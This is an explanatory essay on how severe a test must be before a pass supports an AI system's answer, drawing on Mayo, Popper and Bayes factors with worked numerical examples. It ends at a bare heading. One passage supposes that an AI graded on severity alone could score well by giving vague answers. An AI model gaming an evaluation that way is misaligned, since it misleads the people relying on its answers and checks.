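# The severity of tests that an AI proposes for its own answers

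## When does passing a test count in favour of an AI's answer?

An AI system that answers a question can often also propose a test of its answer, such as a laboratory experiment, a program to run, or a statement for a proof checker to verify. The severity of the test is, roughly, the probability that the answer would have failed if it were wrong. Passing a severe test is good evidence for the answer, but passing a test that nearly any answer would have passed is very weak evidence, however carefully people ran it.

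Some laboratories already use AI systems that supply both an answer and the test it has to pass. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a drug against dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin, a group of cooperating AI agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse, chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses, and human researchers did the bench work. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system chooses biological questions, recommends experiments on brewer's yeast to test them, and evaluates the results, according to Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist also proposes experiments for its own hypotheses, according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence*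 (2026).

### The minimal principle of evidence

Passing a test shows that the results agree with the answer, but a test can produce agreement even when the answer is wrong. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a minimum requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no capacity to expose the claim's flaws. She calls such a result "bad evidence, no test", even if there was a slim chance that the method would find disagreement.

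Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for cancer treatment tailored by a model that was supposed to predict from tumour data how a patient would respond to different chemotherapies. The usual check on such a model is to build it on one part of the data and see how well it predicts the part held back. A student who raised the alarm said that for this check the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best, and had removed over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the two parts of the data separate, the model predicted no better than chance. Holding data back is a good check, but the model could hardly have failed it once the samples that fitted poorly were gone.

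A poorly tested claim can still be probable. Physicists thought the Higgs particle was probable, if not necessary, before they had tested for it well, which Mayo says happened only around 2012. Likewise, an AI's answer can be probably right even if the check it just passed adds no evidence for it.

This weak form of the principle only rules evidence out. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) restates it alongside Mayo's strong form, under which a claim passes with severity if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed if it were false. Mayo also defines a formal severity function that depends on the observed outcome, but two probabilities are enough for a plain pass or fail.

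### What a pass does to the probability of an answer

A *check* is a procedure together with a *pass criterion*, a rule, fixed in advance, for which outcomes count as a pass. The rule is fixed in advance because people who choose it after seeing the outcome can make almost any outcome count. Some scientific journals address this problem with Registered Reports, in which researchers commit, before collecting data, to which outcomes would confirm or disconfirm their hypothesis. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies the same approach to language models by requiring a model's research proposal to specify a minimal controlled experiment, a metric, and the results that would support or falsify the proposed idea.

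The *true pass rate*, *t*, is the probability that the check passes when the answer is right. The *false pass rate*, *f*, is the probability that it passes when the answer is wrong in a stated way. Usually, the stated way is that a *rival answer*, a different possible answer to the same question, is true instead. The false pass rate therefore depends on the rival, since a check may catch one almost every time and miss another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an analysis of systems that generate many candidate answers and keep one that a verifier accepts, uses the same two quantities under the names true positive rate and false positive rate. It indexes the false positive rate by task because a verifier may accept wrong answers more often on some tasks than on others.

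Write π for the probability of the answer before the test and *q* for its probability after a pass. An answer can be right and pass, which has probability π*t*, or be wrong and pass, which has probability (1−π)*f*. Bayes' rule makes *q* the share of all passes that belongs to right answers:

$$q = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If there are several rivals, *f* here is the average of their values, weighted by how probable each rival is if the answer is wrong. Statisticians disagree about whether a number such as π should be used to assess a test. One way to estimate π for an AI system is from its record on similar questions.

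Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the same formula for an answer that a verifier has accepted, and also puts it in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the outcome if the answer is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. A single pass can multiply the odds by at most this ratio, whatever produced the answer. A pass establishes that the answer is right if *f* is zero, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1. It is easy to overlook that a pass is uninformative when the AI is good. If a system is right nine times in ten and its checks pass everything, nine in ten of the answers that pass will be right, and people may well credit the checks with a success rate that comes entirely from the system.

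Aksu's proof relies on the assumption that the verifier's errors are independent of the answerer's, conditional on whether the answer is correct. That is a lot to assume when one AI writes both the answer and the check, because a single misunderstanding can affect both.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026), who is also the Chalmers study's senior author, argues from Bayes' rule that AI scientists should select experiments whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses. An experiment that every hypothesis predicts equally well provides little information, even if its result agrees with all of them.

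People who have to act on an answer often know how sure they need to be and want to know how lax a check they can afford. For that purpose the formula can be solved for *f*:

$$f = \frac{t\,\pi\,(1-q)}{(1-\pi)\,q}$$

This is the largest false pass rate at which a pass still lifts the answer from π to *q*.

### A worked example

Suppose that the yield of a chemical factory has fallen, and an AI says that a contaminated reagent has cut it by 6 percentage points. Single batches vary anyway, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The rival answer is that the reagent is harmless and the loss has some other cause, say a faulty thermostat. The managers think the two equally likely, so π = 0.5. (All the figures are invented, and the variation is assumed to follow a normal distribution.)

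In Check 1, the factory makes one batch with new reagent and one with the old, and any rise in yield counts as a pass. The difference between two single batches has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points. If the AI is right, the expected difference is 6 points, which lies 1.41 standard deviations above zero, and the new batch comes out ahead with probability 0.92. If the reagent is harmless, either batch is as likely as the other to come out ahead, so *f* = 0.50. The likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.50, or about 1.8, and

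$$q = \frac{0.5 \times 0.92}{0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.46}{0.71} \approx 0.65$$

Check 2 compares nine batches with nine and demands an average rise of at least 3 points. The average of nine batches has a standard deviation of 3/√9 = 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has one of √2 = 1.41. The threshold of 3 points lies halfway between the 6 that the AI's answer predicts and the zero that the rival predicts, 2.12 standard deviations from each. That gives *t* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.017, a ratio of about 58, and

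$$q = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.017} \approx 0.98$$

| | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | 1 new, 1 old | 9 new, 9 old |
| Pass criterion | any rise | average rise of 3 points or more |
| True pass rate *t* | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| False pass rate *f* | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| Likelihood ratio *t*/*f* | 1.8 | 58 |
| *q* after a pass, from π = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| *q* after a pass, from π = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

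The two checks are almost equally good at passing a right answer, so trying them only on cases where the AI was known to be right would show little difference between them. Nearly all the difference in how strongly a pass supports the answer comes from *f*. Suppose the managers want to be 95% sure before they throw away their stock of reagent. For Check 1, with *t* at 0.92, the largest tolerable *f* is 0.92 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.048, and the actual figure is ten times that. Raising *t* to 1 would increase the limit only to 0.053. Check 2's *f* is well below its limit of 0.052.

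The limit depends heavily on how probable the answer was before the check. If contaminated deliveries are rare and the managers begin at π = 0.1, the tolerable *f* for Check 2 drops to 0.0057, about a third of the check's actual *f*. A pass then raises that probability to 0.87. So no check is severe enough in general, since the eighteen batches that suffice for a plausible answer are too few for a surprising one.

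Check 1 is useful when an answer fails it. A right answer fails with probability 0.08 and a wrong one with probability 0.50, so a failure lowers the managers' probability that the answer is right from 0.5 to about 0.14. The check is therefore quite a reasonable low-effort way to screen out bad answers.

Check 2's false pass rate of 0.017 assumes that the reagent is harmless. If the reagent is contaminated but accounts for a loss of only 2 points, the AI's answer is still wrong, and Check 2 passes it with probability 0.24. The figure of 0.017 also assumes that staff run the check as written. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which treats a person's questioning of a language model as a series of checks, gives each check an ideal bound on false passes and a separate bound on how reliably the person carries it out, then combines the two. Suppose that the factory's staff botch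 one run in twenty and that, in the worst case, every botched run passes. The false pass rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.017 = 0.066, the likelihood ratio falls from 58 to about 15, and *q* falls from 0.98 to 0.94. When a check is strict, mistakes in running it can easily cause most of the false passes.

### Testable, tested and reproducible

An answer can be testable even if a given check doesn't test it. Whether the check's result can be reproduced has little to do with whether the answer is testable or whether the check tests it.

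The factory answer is clearly testable, because it names a cause and a size, and many possible yields would contradict it. It would be just as testable if the managers ran a useless check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that systems which verify testability tend to check whether a hypothesis is specific, falsifiable in principle and tied to a measurable outcome. They seldom check whether the agent has identified the comparison that would settle it. *When AI Does Science* (2025) also requires every AI claim to be testable and falsifiable, but it goes further. It evaluates three radiation biology hypotheses from the AI scientist KOSMOS, and compares one claimed correlation with null simulations, which are simulated data in which the claimed relation is absent. The share of these simulations that produce an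 equally strong correlation is an estimate of *f*.

A check can also be a decent test of a claim other than the one people care about. The experiments that led Robin to the glaucoma drug ripasudil measured whether retinal cells in culture took up more debris, so they bear directly on a claim about cells. The claim that the drug treats macular degeneration in patients goes much further, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers themselves think such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Changing several things at once is a less visible way to test the wrong thing. If the factory repairs its thermostat before making the batches with new reagent, the yield will rise whichever answer is right. Ding and colleagues write that research agents verify that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely that the comparison was clean.

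People readily mistake reproducibility for truth. The AI could instead have proposed making one batch with new reagent and counting it as a pass if the yield beats the lowest of the 200 batches made since the trouble began. If the reagent is harmless, the new batch is just one more of the same kind, and its chance of not being the worst of the 201 is 200/201, or 0.995. If the AI is right, the chance is even closer to 1. Any laboratory that repeats the procedure will almost certainly get a pass, but that pass raises π only from 0.5 to about 0.501.

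*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) proves that false results can have a reproducibility rate arbitrarily close to 1. One of its examples is a researcher who sets the threshold for statistical significance so loosely that the test rejects every hypothesis, including true ones. Anyone who replicates the study with the same threshold will reject them too. *Statistics in Service of Metascience* (2024) gives an even simpler example, an estimation method that always returns the same constant, whatever the data.

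This limits what open code can show about an AI's research. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, and 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Such releases let other people reproduce a result, but they don't show whether the study's design could have produced a result against the hypothesis.

*The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory of reproducibility* (2023) points out that a true result can still fail to reproduce. If the AI is right about the reagent, two independent runs of Check 1 will both pass only 85% of the time.

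## What is a severe test, and how is severity calculated?

The idea that a claim earns support only by surviving tests it could have failed comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he argued that the content of a theory lies in the outcomes it rules out. A theory that planets move only in ellipses around the sun rules out nearly every path a planet could take, so astronomers would probably notice if it were wrong. A theory compatible with every path would give them no information about how planets move. Popper called the standing a theory gains by passing risky tests *corroboration*, and he distinguished it from probability. A theory that rules out more outcomes has more ways to be false, so it is less probable initially, but it gains more corroboration when its predictions come true.

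### Risky predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated the point in 1978 with an imaginary theory of the weather. If the theory predicts rain at some time next April, nobody will be impressed when it rains. Nor will they be impressed by a correct prediction of more rain in April than in May, however statistically significant the difference. A correct forecast of exactly seven rainy days might look like a lucky coincidence. Naming the right seven days would make people take the theory seriously, and getting the inches of rain right for each day, within a reasonable tolerance, would suggest that it has a lot going for it. (Meehl later devised an index that takes the width of the tolerance into account.)

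*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a numerical example using rain forecasts. A 30-day month has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns of wet and dry days. A forecast of exactly three rainy days fits 4,060 of these patterns, and a forecast that names the three days fits one.

Counting the patterns a forecast forbids can mislead, though, because some patterns are much more probable than others. Suppose that each day has a 10% chance of rain, independently of the rest. Even if the theory is worthless, a forecast of exactly three rainy days in the month has a 0.24 probability of coming true, although it forbids 99.9996% of the patterns. A forecast of rain on three named days and no others has a probability of about 0.00006. A prediction is risky only if it forbids outcomes that would probably have happened if the theory were false.

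Popper's own measure of severity does use probabilities. In the notes at the end of his book, Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, compares the probability of the evidence *e* given the hypothesis *h* and background knowledge *b* with its probability given the background knowledge alone:

$$S(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e \mid h,b) - p(e \mid b)}{p(e \mid h,b) + p(e \mid b)}$$

The measure is zero if the evidence was just as probable without the hypothesis, and close to 1 if the hypothesis predicts something that was otherwise very improbable. With the 10% chance of rain, a forecast of three rainy days scores 0.62, and a forecast that names the three days scores 0.9999. Both scores assume that the theory makes its forecast with certainty and was very improbable beforehand.

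That last condition matters when the measure is applied to an AI's answers. The background probability of the evidence, *p*(*e* | *b*), includes the chance that the hypothesis is true and the evidence occurs. In the factory example, the managers give the AI's answer a probability of 0.5, so *p*(*e* | *b*) is at least half of *p*(*e* | *h*, *b*), and the measure cannot exceed 1/3 even for a check that no wrong answer passes. Popper thought that the bold theories he cared about had a probability at or near zero, where this limit has little or no effect. For an answer that was already plausible before the check, the false pass rate describes the check better because it doesn't depend on the prior probability.

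In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper also warned that such a formula measures corroboration only if the evidence comes from sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis, and that no formula can capture sincerity. Someone who ran ten tests and reports only the one that the hypothesis passed can enter the same numbers into the formula as someone who ran only that test.

A theory can fail a risky test and still be true. Meehl points out that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions and a description of the experimental conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory, an assumption or the description is false. For example, if the factory's new reagent came from the same contaminated shipment as the old one, the AI's answer would fail its check even though it was right.

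### Mayo's two conditions and the severity function

Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, starts with Popper's view that only serious attempts to refute a theory can support it, especially attempts to find faults where our knowledge suggests they might be. She argues that his followers made little progress because they could not show why anyone should accept this principle. Her own account judges a test by its capacity to find faults, which people can often calculate, instead of by the tester's sincerity.

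The strong principle mentioned earlier has two conditions. The data must agree with the claim (S-1), and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false (S-2). Mayo writes SEV(*T*, *x*, *C*) for the severity with which claim *C* passes test *T* with outcome *x*. Because severity depends on all three, a test has no severity of its own, and the same outcome can be good evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for a bolder one.

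Her standard example comes from *Ingenious and Severe Tests* (2018), a chapter of her book. After an accident at a water plant, engineers repair the cooling system, which is meant to keep the mean temperature of the discharged water from going much above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard deviation (its *standard error*) of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The engineers will report an indication that the water is too hot if the average is 152 or more. The average is exactly 152.

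Take first the claim that the true mean μ is above 150. The average agrees with it, so S-1 holds. For S-2, suppose that the claim is false. The hardest case to tell apart from a true claim is a mean of exactly 150, because cooler water would produce even lower averages. Writing *X̄* for the average and *Z* for its distance from the true mean in standard errors,

$$SEV(\mu > 150) = \Pr(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 150) = \Pr(Z \le 2) \approx 0.98$$

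(Mayo prints 0.97, but the exact value is 0.977.) If the water were at 150, the average would almost always be lower than the one observed, so the engineers have a good indication that the water is above 150.

Now take the claim that the mean is above 153, which would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The calculation is the same except for the boundary:

$$SEV(\mu > 153) = \Pr(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 153) = \Pr(Z \le -1) \approx 0.16$$

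If the water were at 153, 84% of samples would have averaged above 152. The measurements therefore support "above 150" but are very weak evidence for "above 153".

A severity of 0.98 means that this procedure would have had a 98% probability of producing a lower average if the claim were false. *Severe Testing*, Mayo's encyclopedia entry on the subject, applies the number to the method as a whole instead of the claim. It is easily mistaken for a 98% probability that the water is too hot, but that probability also depends on how common overheating is. If 1 repaired plant in 100 discharges water at 153 degrees and the other 99 discharge it at 150, only 27% of the plants whose average reaches 152 are overheated.

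Severity rises as a claim gets weaker. The average of 152 supports "above 149" with severity 0.999, and Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, accept that a trivially true claim passes with maximal severity, but reply that scientists have to balance severity against informativeness. Van Dongen and colleagues see the neglect of specific predictions as a serious fault, and propose a Bayesian definition of severity that rewards them. An AI system graded on severity alone could do well by giving vague answers, so graders need to decide how specific an answer has to be before they ask how severely a check tests it.

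### When a test finds nothing

Suppose instead that the average had been 151. This is below the cut-off, so the result is not statistically significant, but it gives the engineers little reason to conclude that the water is fine. If the true mean were only just over 150, an average above 151 would have turned up only 16% of the time, so the test had little chance of exposing a small excess. The claim "at most 150" therefore passes with a severity of just 0.16.

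It does rule out larger excesses. Water at 153 would have produced an average above 151 in 98% of samples, so "at most 153" passes with severity 0.98. Mayo and Spanos give an everyday example of this reasoning. If several scales that easily register a 0.1-pound potato show no change in George's weight after a trip to Paris, that is good evidence that he gained no more than some small amount, but it can't show that he gained nothing.

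| Temperature *m* | Severity of "above *m*" after an average of 152 | Severity of "at most *m*" after an average of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Particle physicists have long used a numerically equivalent method, according to Cousins (2020), in *Connections between statistical practice in elementary particle physics and the severity concept*. Many of their searches for new particles or forces find nothing, and they then publish an upper limit on how strong the new effect could be. If the water temperature measurements average 151 degrees, the 95% upper limit on the water temperature is 151 + 1.645, or about 152.6 degrees. The claim that the temperature is at most 152.6 degrees also passes with severity 0.95.

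### Severity and power

The *power* of a test is the probability that its result will cross the cut-off if the effect has a stated size. At the water plant, the average has a 0.84 probability of reaching 152 if the true mean is 153, so the test's power against 153 is 0.84. People can calculate power before they have any data, whereas the severity function uses the actual result.

When a result only just reaches the cut-off, the severity of the claim "above 153" is one minus the test's power against 153, or 0.16. So the more power a test has to detect an effect of some size, the less a significant result alone shows that the effect is that large. Mayo and Spanos compare the test to a fishing net. If the mesh is fine enough to catch one-inch guppies, catching a fish is poor evidence that the fish is nine inches long.

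Large samples make this mistake worse. With 10,000 measurements, the standard error at the water plant falls to 0.1 degrees and the cut-off to 150.2. An average of 150.2 is now as significant as an average of 152 was with 100 measurements, but it supports the claim "above 150.5" with a severity of only 0.001, compared with 0.93 for the smaller sample. Mayo's lecture slides, *Ingenious and Severe Tests* (2023), compare the test with the larger sample to a fire alarm that goes off over burnt toast.

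Power is more helpful when the result is not significant. The power against a given temperature is then the lowest possible severity for the claim that the water is no hotter than that. Engineers can use this to plan a test whose silence will mean something. To have power of 0.9 against an excess of γ degrees, at a significance level of 0.025, they need a sample of

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

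With σ = 10 and an excess of 1 degree, that is about 1,050 measurements, over ten times as many as in Mayo's example.

When a result is not significant, severity has the same value as power calculated with the observed result in place of the cut-off. When the result is significant, the two values add up to 1, so a high value of one means a low value of the other. For this reason, Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, rejects some people's description of severity as power calculated this way.

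A claim and its denial can both have a severity of 0.5. After an average of 152, for example, "above 152" and "at most 152" both get that value. *Severe Testing* classes even a severity of 0.8 as poor, since it corresponds to an error probability of 0.2. A check with that severity lets through 20 of every 100 wrong answers of the kind in question. Even if it passes every right answer, a pass raises the probability of an answer only from 0.1 to 0.36. Mayo's example of a very high severity is anything above 0.95, though the arithmetic in the previous section suggests that a surprising answer may need much more.

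### From the severity function to a pass or fail

When a check can only pass or fail, S-1 is met if the answer passes, and S-2 depends on how likely the answer would have been to fail if it were wrong. That probability is the severity, and it equals 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false pass rate. If the reagent is harmless, the factory's Check 2 has a false pass rate of 0.017, so its severity against that rival is 0.98.

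Recording only the pass discards information. Suppose the yield rises by 5 points, with the standard error of 1.41 calculated earlier. The claim that the new reagent raises the yield at all then has a severity of 0.9998, compared with 0.98 for a bare pass. But the AI said that the old reagent was lowering the yield by 6 points, and the claim that the loss is at least 6 points has a severity of only 0.24. Managers who see "pass" next to the AI's answer could easily think the check confirmed the 6-point figure.

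A check has a separate severity for each way in which the answer can be wrong. The severity of Check 2 falls to 0.76 if the contaminated reagent causes a loss of only 2 points, and to about 0.02 if the real cause was a thermostat that staff repaired just before making the batches with new reagent. The lowest of these values is the one that matters, at least for people who can't say which errors are more probable. Bayes' rule uses the average false pass rate, which requires a weight for every possible error and can hide one that the check can't detect. Suppose an answer could contain any one of ten equally probable errors, and a check always catches nine of them and never the tenth. Its average severity is 0.9, but if the answer passes, the only one of these errors it could still contain is the tenth.

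Applied literally, this rule would make every precise answer untestable. If the reagent really causes a loss of 5.9 points, "6 points" is false, but Check 2 passes it about 98% of the time, just as it would if the loss were 6. So people also have to say how far off an answer must be to count as wrong, and calculate severity at that boundary. Mayo does this when she evaluates "above 153" at exactly 153.

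Van Dongen and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the boundary doesn't match the alternatives people face. Suppose the water is normally at 100 degrees and the average again comes out at 152. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16, although the plant is obviously in trouble. That figure is correct for a boundary of 153, because an average of 152 cannot distinguish water at 153.1 from water at 152.9. But if the engineers know that the water is at 100 when the cooling works and at 153 when it has failed, "the cooling has failed" can be wrong only if the water is at 100. Against that alternative, its severity is practically 1. I think the objection mainly shows that we need to choose the alternative before using the formula.

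These figures also depend on assumptions about the measurements. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, water at 150 will give an average of 152 or more half the time, and the severity of "above 150" falls from 0.98 to 0.5. Mayo treats a calculated severity as at most an indication until somebody has audited its assumptions.

### Type I and type II errors

Statisticians distinguish two errors in tests of a *null hypothesis*, which usually states that there is no effect. A *type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, or in Cousins's terms, a false claim of discovery. A *type II error* is failing to reject a false one, or a missed discovery. The significance level limits the probability of a type I error, and power is one minus the probability of a type II error.

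A false pass can be either. If an AI claims an effect, for instance that a drug works, the check passes when the result is significant, so a false pass is a type I error. If the AI claims that its program is correct and the check looks for a fault, the check passes when it finds nothing, and a false pass is a type II error. The water plant test with its cut-off at 152 can serve both purposes:

| Answer under test | Pass criterion | True mean | False pass rate | Type of error |
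|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The water is above 150" | average of 152 or more | 150 | 0.02 | I |
| "The water is at most 150" | average below 152 | 151 | 0.84 | II |
| "The water is at most 150" | average below 152 | 153 | 0.16 | II |

An AI could accurately describe both checks as tests at the 2.5% significance level. That level limits false passes for the claim that the water is too hot, but only false alarms for the claim that it is cool enough. Water that is a degree too hot passes as cool enough 84% of the time. A stricter significance level makes this worse. At a level of 0.001, the cut-off rises to about 153.1, and water at 153 passes 54% of the time instead of 16%.

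### Two technical objections

The phrase "if it were false" in S-2 is less clear than it looks. In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* (2001), Soshichi Uchii argued that under Mayo's 1996 definition, one result can test a hypothesis and its rival equally severely. In his example, a woman tastes a cup of tea and judges whether the milk or the tea went in first. The hypothesis is that she is guessing, and so is right half the time. The rival is that her success rate is 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, each equally probable. These four rates average 0.5, so a correct judgement is equally probable under the hypothesis and its rival. Frequentists, who define probability by long-run frequencies, may object that hypotheses don't have probabilities, so Uchii also describes a version in which someone picks one of five coins at random, where even frequentists can assign these probabilities.

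The same holds only for a single cup, although Uchii writes that it holds for any evidence. Two correct judgements in a row have a probability of 0.25 if the woman is guessing and 0.41 under the rival. Exactly 50 correct out of 100 has a probability of 0.08 if she is guessing and about 0.00000002 under the rival. His example is therefore much weaker than he thought, but he is right that the definition needs to specify what "false" covers. He reports Mayo's answer, also from 1996, that severity must be high against each single alternative and that a frequentist cannot generally give a probability for a mixture of them. The rule that the lowest severity governs follows from this. Uchii considers it a substantial revision of her definition, with the drawback that testers now have to know all the alternatives in advance.

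Mayo's discussion of Jean Perrin suggests a partial way around that problem. In the early twentieth century, Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He could not list every outside influence that might be causing it, but any such influence should push neighbouring particles in roughly the same direction, and he found that neighbours moved independently. This counted against all rivals of that kind, including ones nobody had thought of. Uchii disagrees with this reading and would restrict the rival to a different statistical distribution of the movements. Mayo's argument also depends on all the unlisted rivals having the same consequence, which testers can't always assume.

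Glymour objects to how severity behaves as data accumulate. He proves that if the true mean lies exactly at the boundary, the severity of the claim that it is above the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. This happens because severity uses the observed result as its threshold, and that result shifts along with the distribution it comes from. If engineers accept any claim with a severity above 0.95 and the water is at exactly 153, they will wrongly accept "above 153" in 5% of cases, whether they take 100 measurements or a million. Power, by contrast, approaches 1 as the sample grows, because its cut-off stays fixed in standard errors while the distribution under a real effect moves away from it. Glymour concludes that mistakes of this kind disappear with more data only if the severity that people require also rises towards 1 as the sample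 grows. No single schedule for raising it works uniformly for every size of effect.

The proof concerns a claim that is false by the smallest possible margin, and the problem goes away in large samples if the margin is fixed. If the water is at 152.5, the false claim "above 153" reaches a severity of 0.95 in 1.6% of samples of 100, and practically never in samples of 10,000. An ordinary significance test at a fixed 5% level behaves the same way at its boundary, and Glymour compares raising the required severity to lowering the significance level. Mayo and Spanos had argued in 2011 that good behaviour in infinitely large samples doesn't help judge a test with the sample at hand. More data will make a check better at rejecting answers that are wrong by a given amount, but it won't lower the false pass rate at the boundary unless people also make the pass criterion stricter.

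## Should a passed test be judged by error rates or by likelihood ratios?

Check 2 at the factory has a severity of 0.98 and a likelihood ratio of 58. Both numbers come from the same two pass rates, but statisticians have argued since at least the 1960s about which kind of number measures evidence. They would disagree about some of the checks that an AI could propose.

### The likelihood principle

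According to the *likelihood principle*, all the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses lies in how probable each hypothesis made the data. A common argument for this principle starts from the premise that evidence is whatever should change the odds between hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, data change the odds only by the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the probabilities of the observed data. Outcomes that could have happened but didn't are therefore irrelevant, and so are the experimenters' plans for dealing with them.

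Mayo calls people who judge a result by the error rates of the method behind it "error statisticians". They reject the first premise and think the plans matter, because whether a method would probably have exposed a false claim depends on what it would have reported with other data.

Suppose an AI claims to predict better than chance which of two yeast strains will grow faster, and it gets 9 of 12 predictions right, missing the last. If the laboratory had planned twelve predictions, a guesser would have done at least this well with probability 0.073. If it had planned to stop at the third mistake, a guesser would have lasted at least this long with probability 0.033. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only under the second plan. Yet under both plans, a success rate of 75% makes these twelve results 4.8 times as probable as guessing does. Supporters of the likelihood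 principle conclude that the results are the same evidence under both plans. Error statisticians see two different tests, one of which misleads people more often.

In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a proof that the likelihood principle follows from principles that frequentists accept. Mayo considers the proof unsound. Her 2025 journal article *Severe Testing* also points out that Birnbaum later gave up judging evidence by likelihoods alone, because they offered no general way to control how often people draw wrong conclusions.

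### Severity as an expected Bayes factor

Many Bayesians infer from the likelihood principle that severity is irrelevant to evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues, who are also Bayesians, disagree. They fault Mayo's definition of severity for neglecting specific predictions and for not saying which rivals a claim is tested against. But they think severity matters when people design a test. They concede that once the data are in, the evidence is the same however severe the test was.

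Their measure of evidence is the *Bayes factor*, which is the likelihood ratio with any unknown quantities averaged over a prior distribution. A severe test, on their account, is one that people can expect to produce a Bayes factor far from 1, whichever hypothesis it favours. They measure this by the expected absolute logarithm of the Bayes factor. For a check with a finite number of possible outcomes *y*, it is

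$$E\,|\log BF| = \sum_y p(y)\,|\log BF(y)|$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of the outcome averaged over the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability. The result is zero if the hypotheses make the same predictions. Because of the logarithm, a Bayes factor of 10 counts as much as one of 1/10.

The factory checks have two outcomes each. If the managers think the AI's answer and its rival equally likely, the calculation (with natural logarithms) is as follows:

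| | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Log Bayes factor after a pass | 0.61 | 4.06 |
| Probability of a failure | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Log Bayes factor after a failure | −1.85 | −4.06 |
| Expected absolute log Bayes factor | 0.97 | 4.06 |

For Check 1, the last line is 0.71 × 0.61 + 0.29 × 1.85 = 0.97. After converting the scores back from logarithms, the managers can expect Check 1 to change the odds by a factor of about 2.6 and Check 2 by a factor of 58. If staff report the measured rise in yield instead of only a pass or fail, the logarithmic scores increase to 1.40 for Check 1 and 9.05 for Check 2.

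Specific hypotheses also tend to raise the score. In an invented example, van Dongen and colleagues compare two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, with 20 patients each. A vague hypothesis puts the first treatment's success rate below 50% and the second's above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. Compared with a model that allows any pair of rates, the test's expected score is 3.14 for the vague hypothesis and 6.32 for the specific one. If a quarter of the patients recover on the first treatment and three quarters on the second, the Bayes factors are 3.9 and 16.5. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all possible pairs, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4, however many patients take part. *Severe Testing* replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities already measure this risk.

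The expected score helps people decide whether a test is worth running, but it can be a poor guide to what a pass would prove. More than half of Check 1's score comes from its failures, which are rarer but more informative than its passes. The problem is worse when a right answer can never fail. Suppose a software test passes every correct program and 99% of faulty ones. A failure then proves that the program is faulty, so both its log Bayes factor and the expected score are infinite, but a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Van Dongen and colleagues mention in a footnote the objection that the measure becomes infinite when a hypothesis rules out an outcome. The ratio *t*/*f* is a better measure of what a pass proves.

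Van Dongen and colleagues also want experimenters to calculate in advance how often a Bayes factor will favor the wrong hypothesis. In one of their examples, a study with 36 people per group has a 9.6% chance of yielding misleading evidence against a real effect, and increasing each group to 190 reduces this to 0.2%. They then restate Mayo's principle to say that there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and there was a low probability of misleading evidence for the claim if its competitor is true.

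*Severe Testing* calls this a contradiction, because under the likelihood principle the second condition can't affect the evidence once the data are in. The charge is correct as long as they keep the words "if and only if". They could drop the second condition from their definition of evidence and use it only to choose between designs, which is where they say severity belongs anyway. But then their account would no longer tell readers of a finished study how well the study tested its claim, which is what Mayo wants from severity.

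### The white swan

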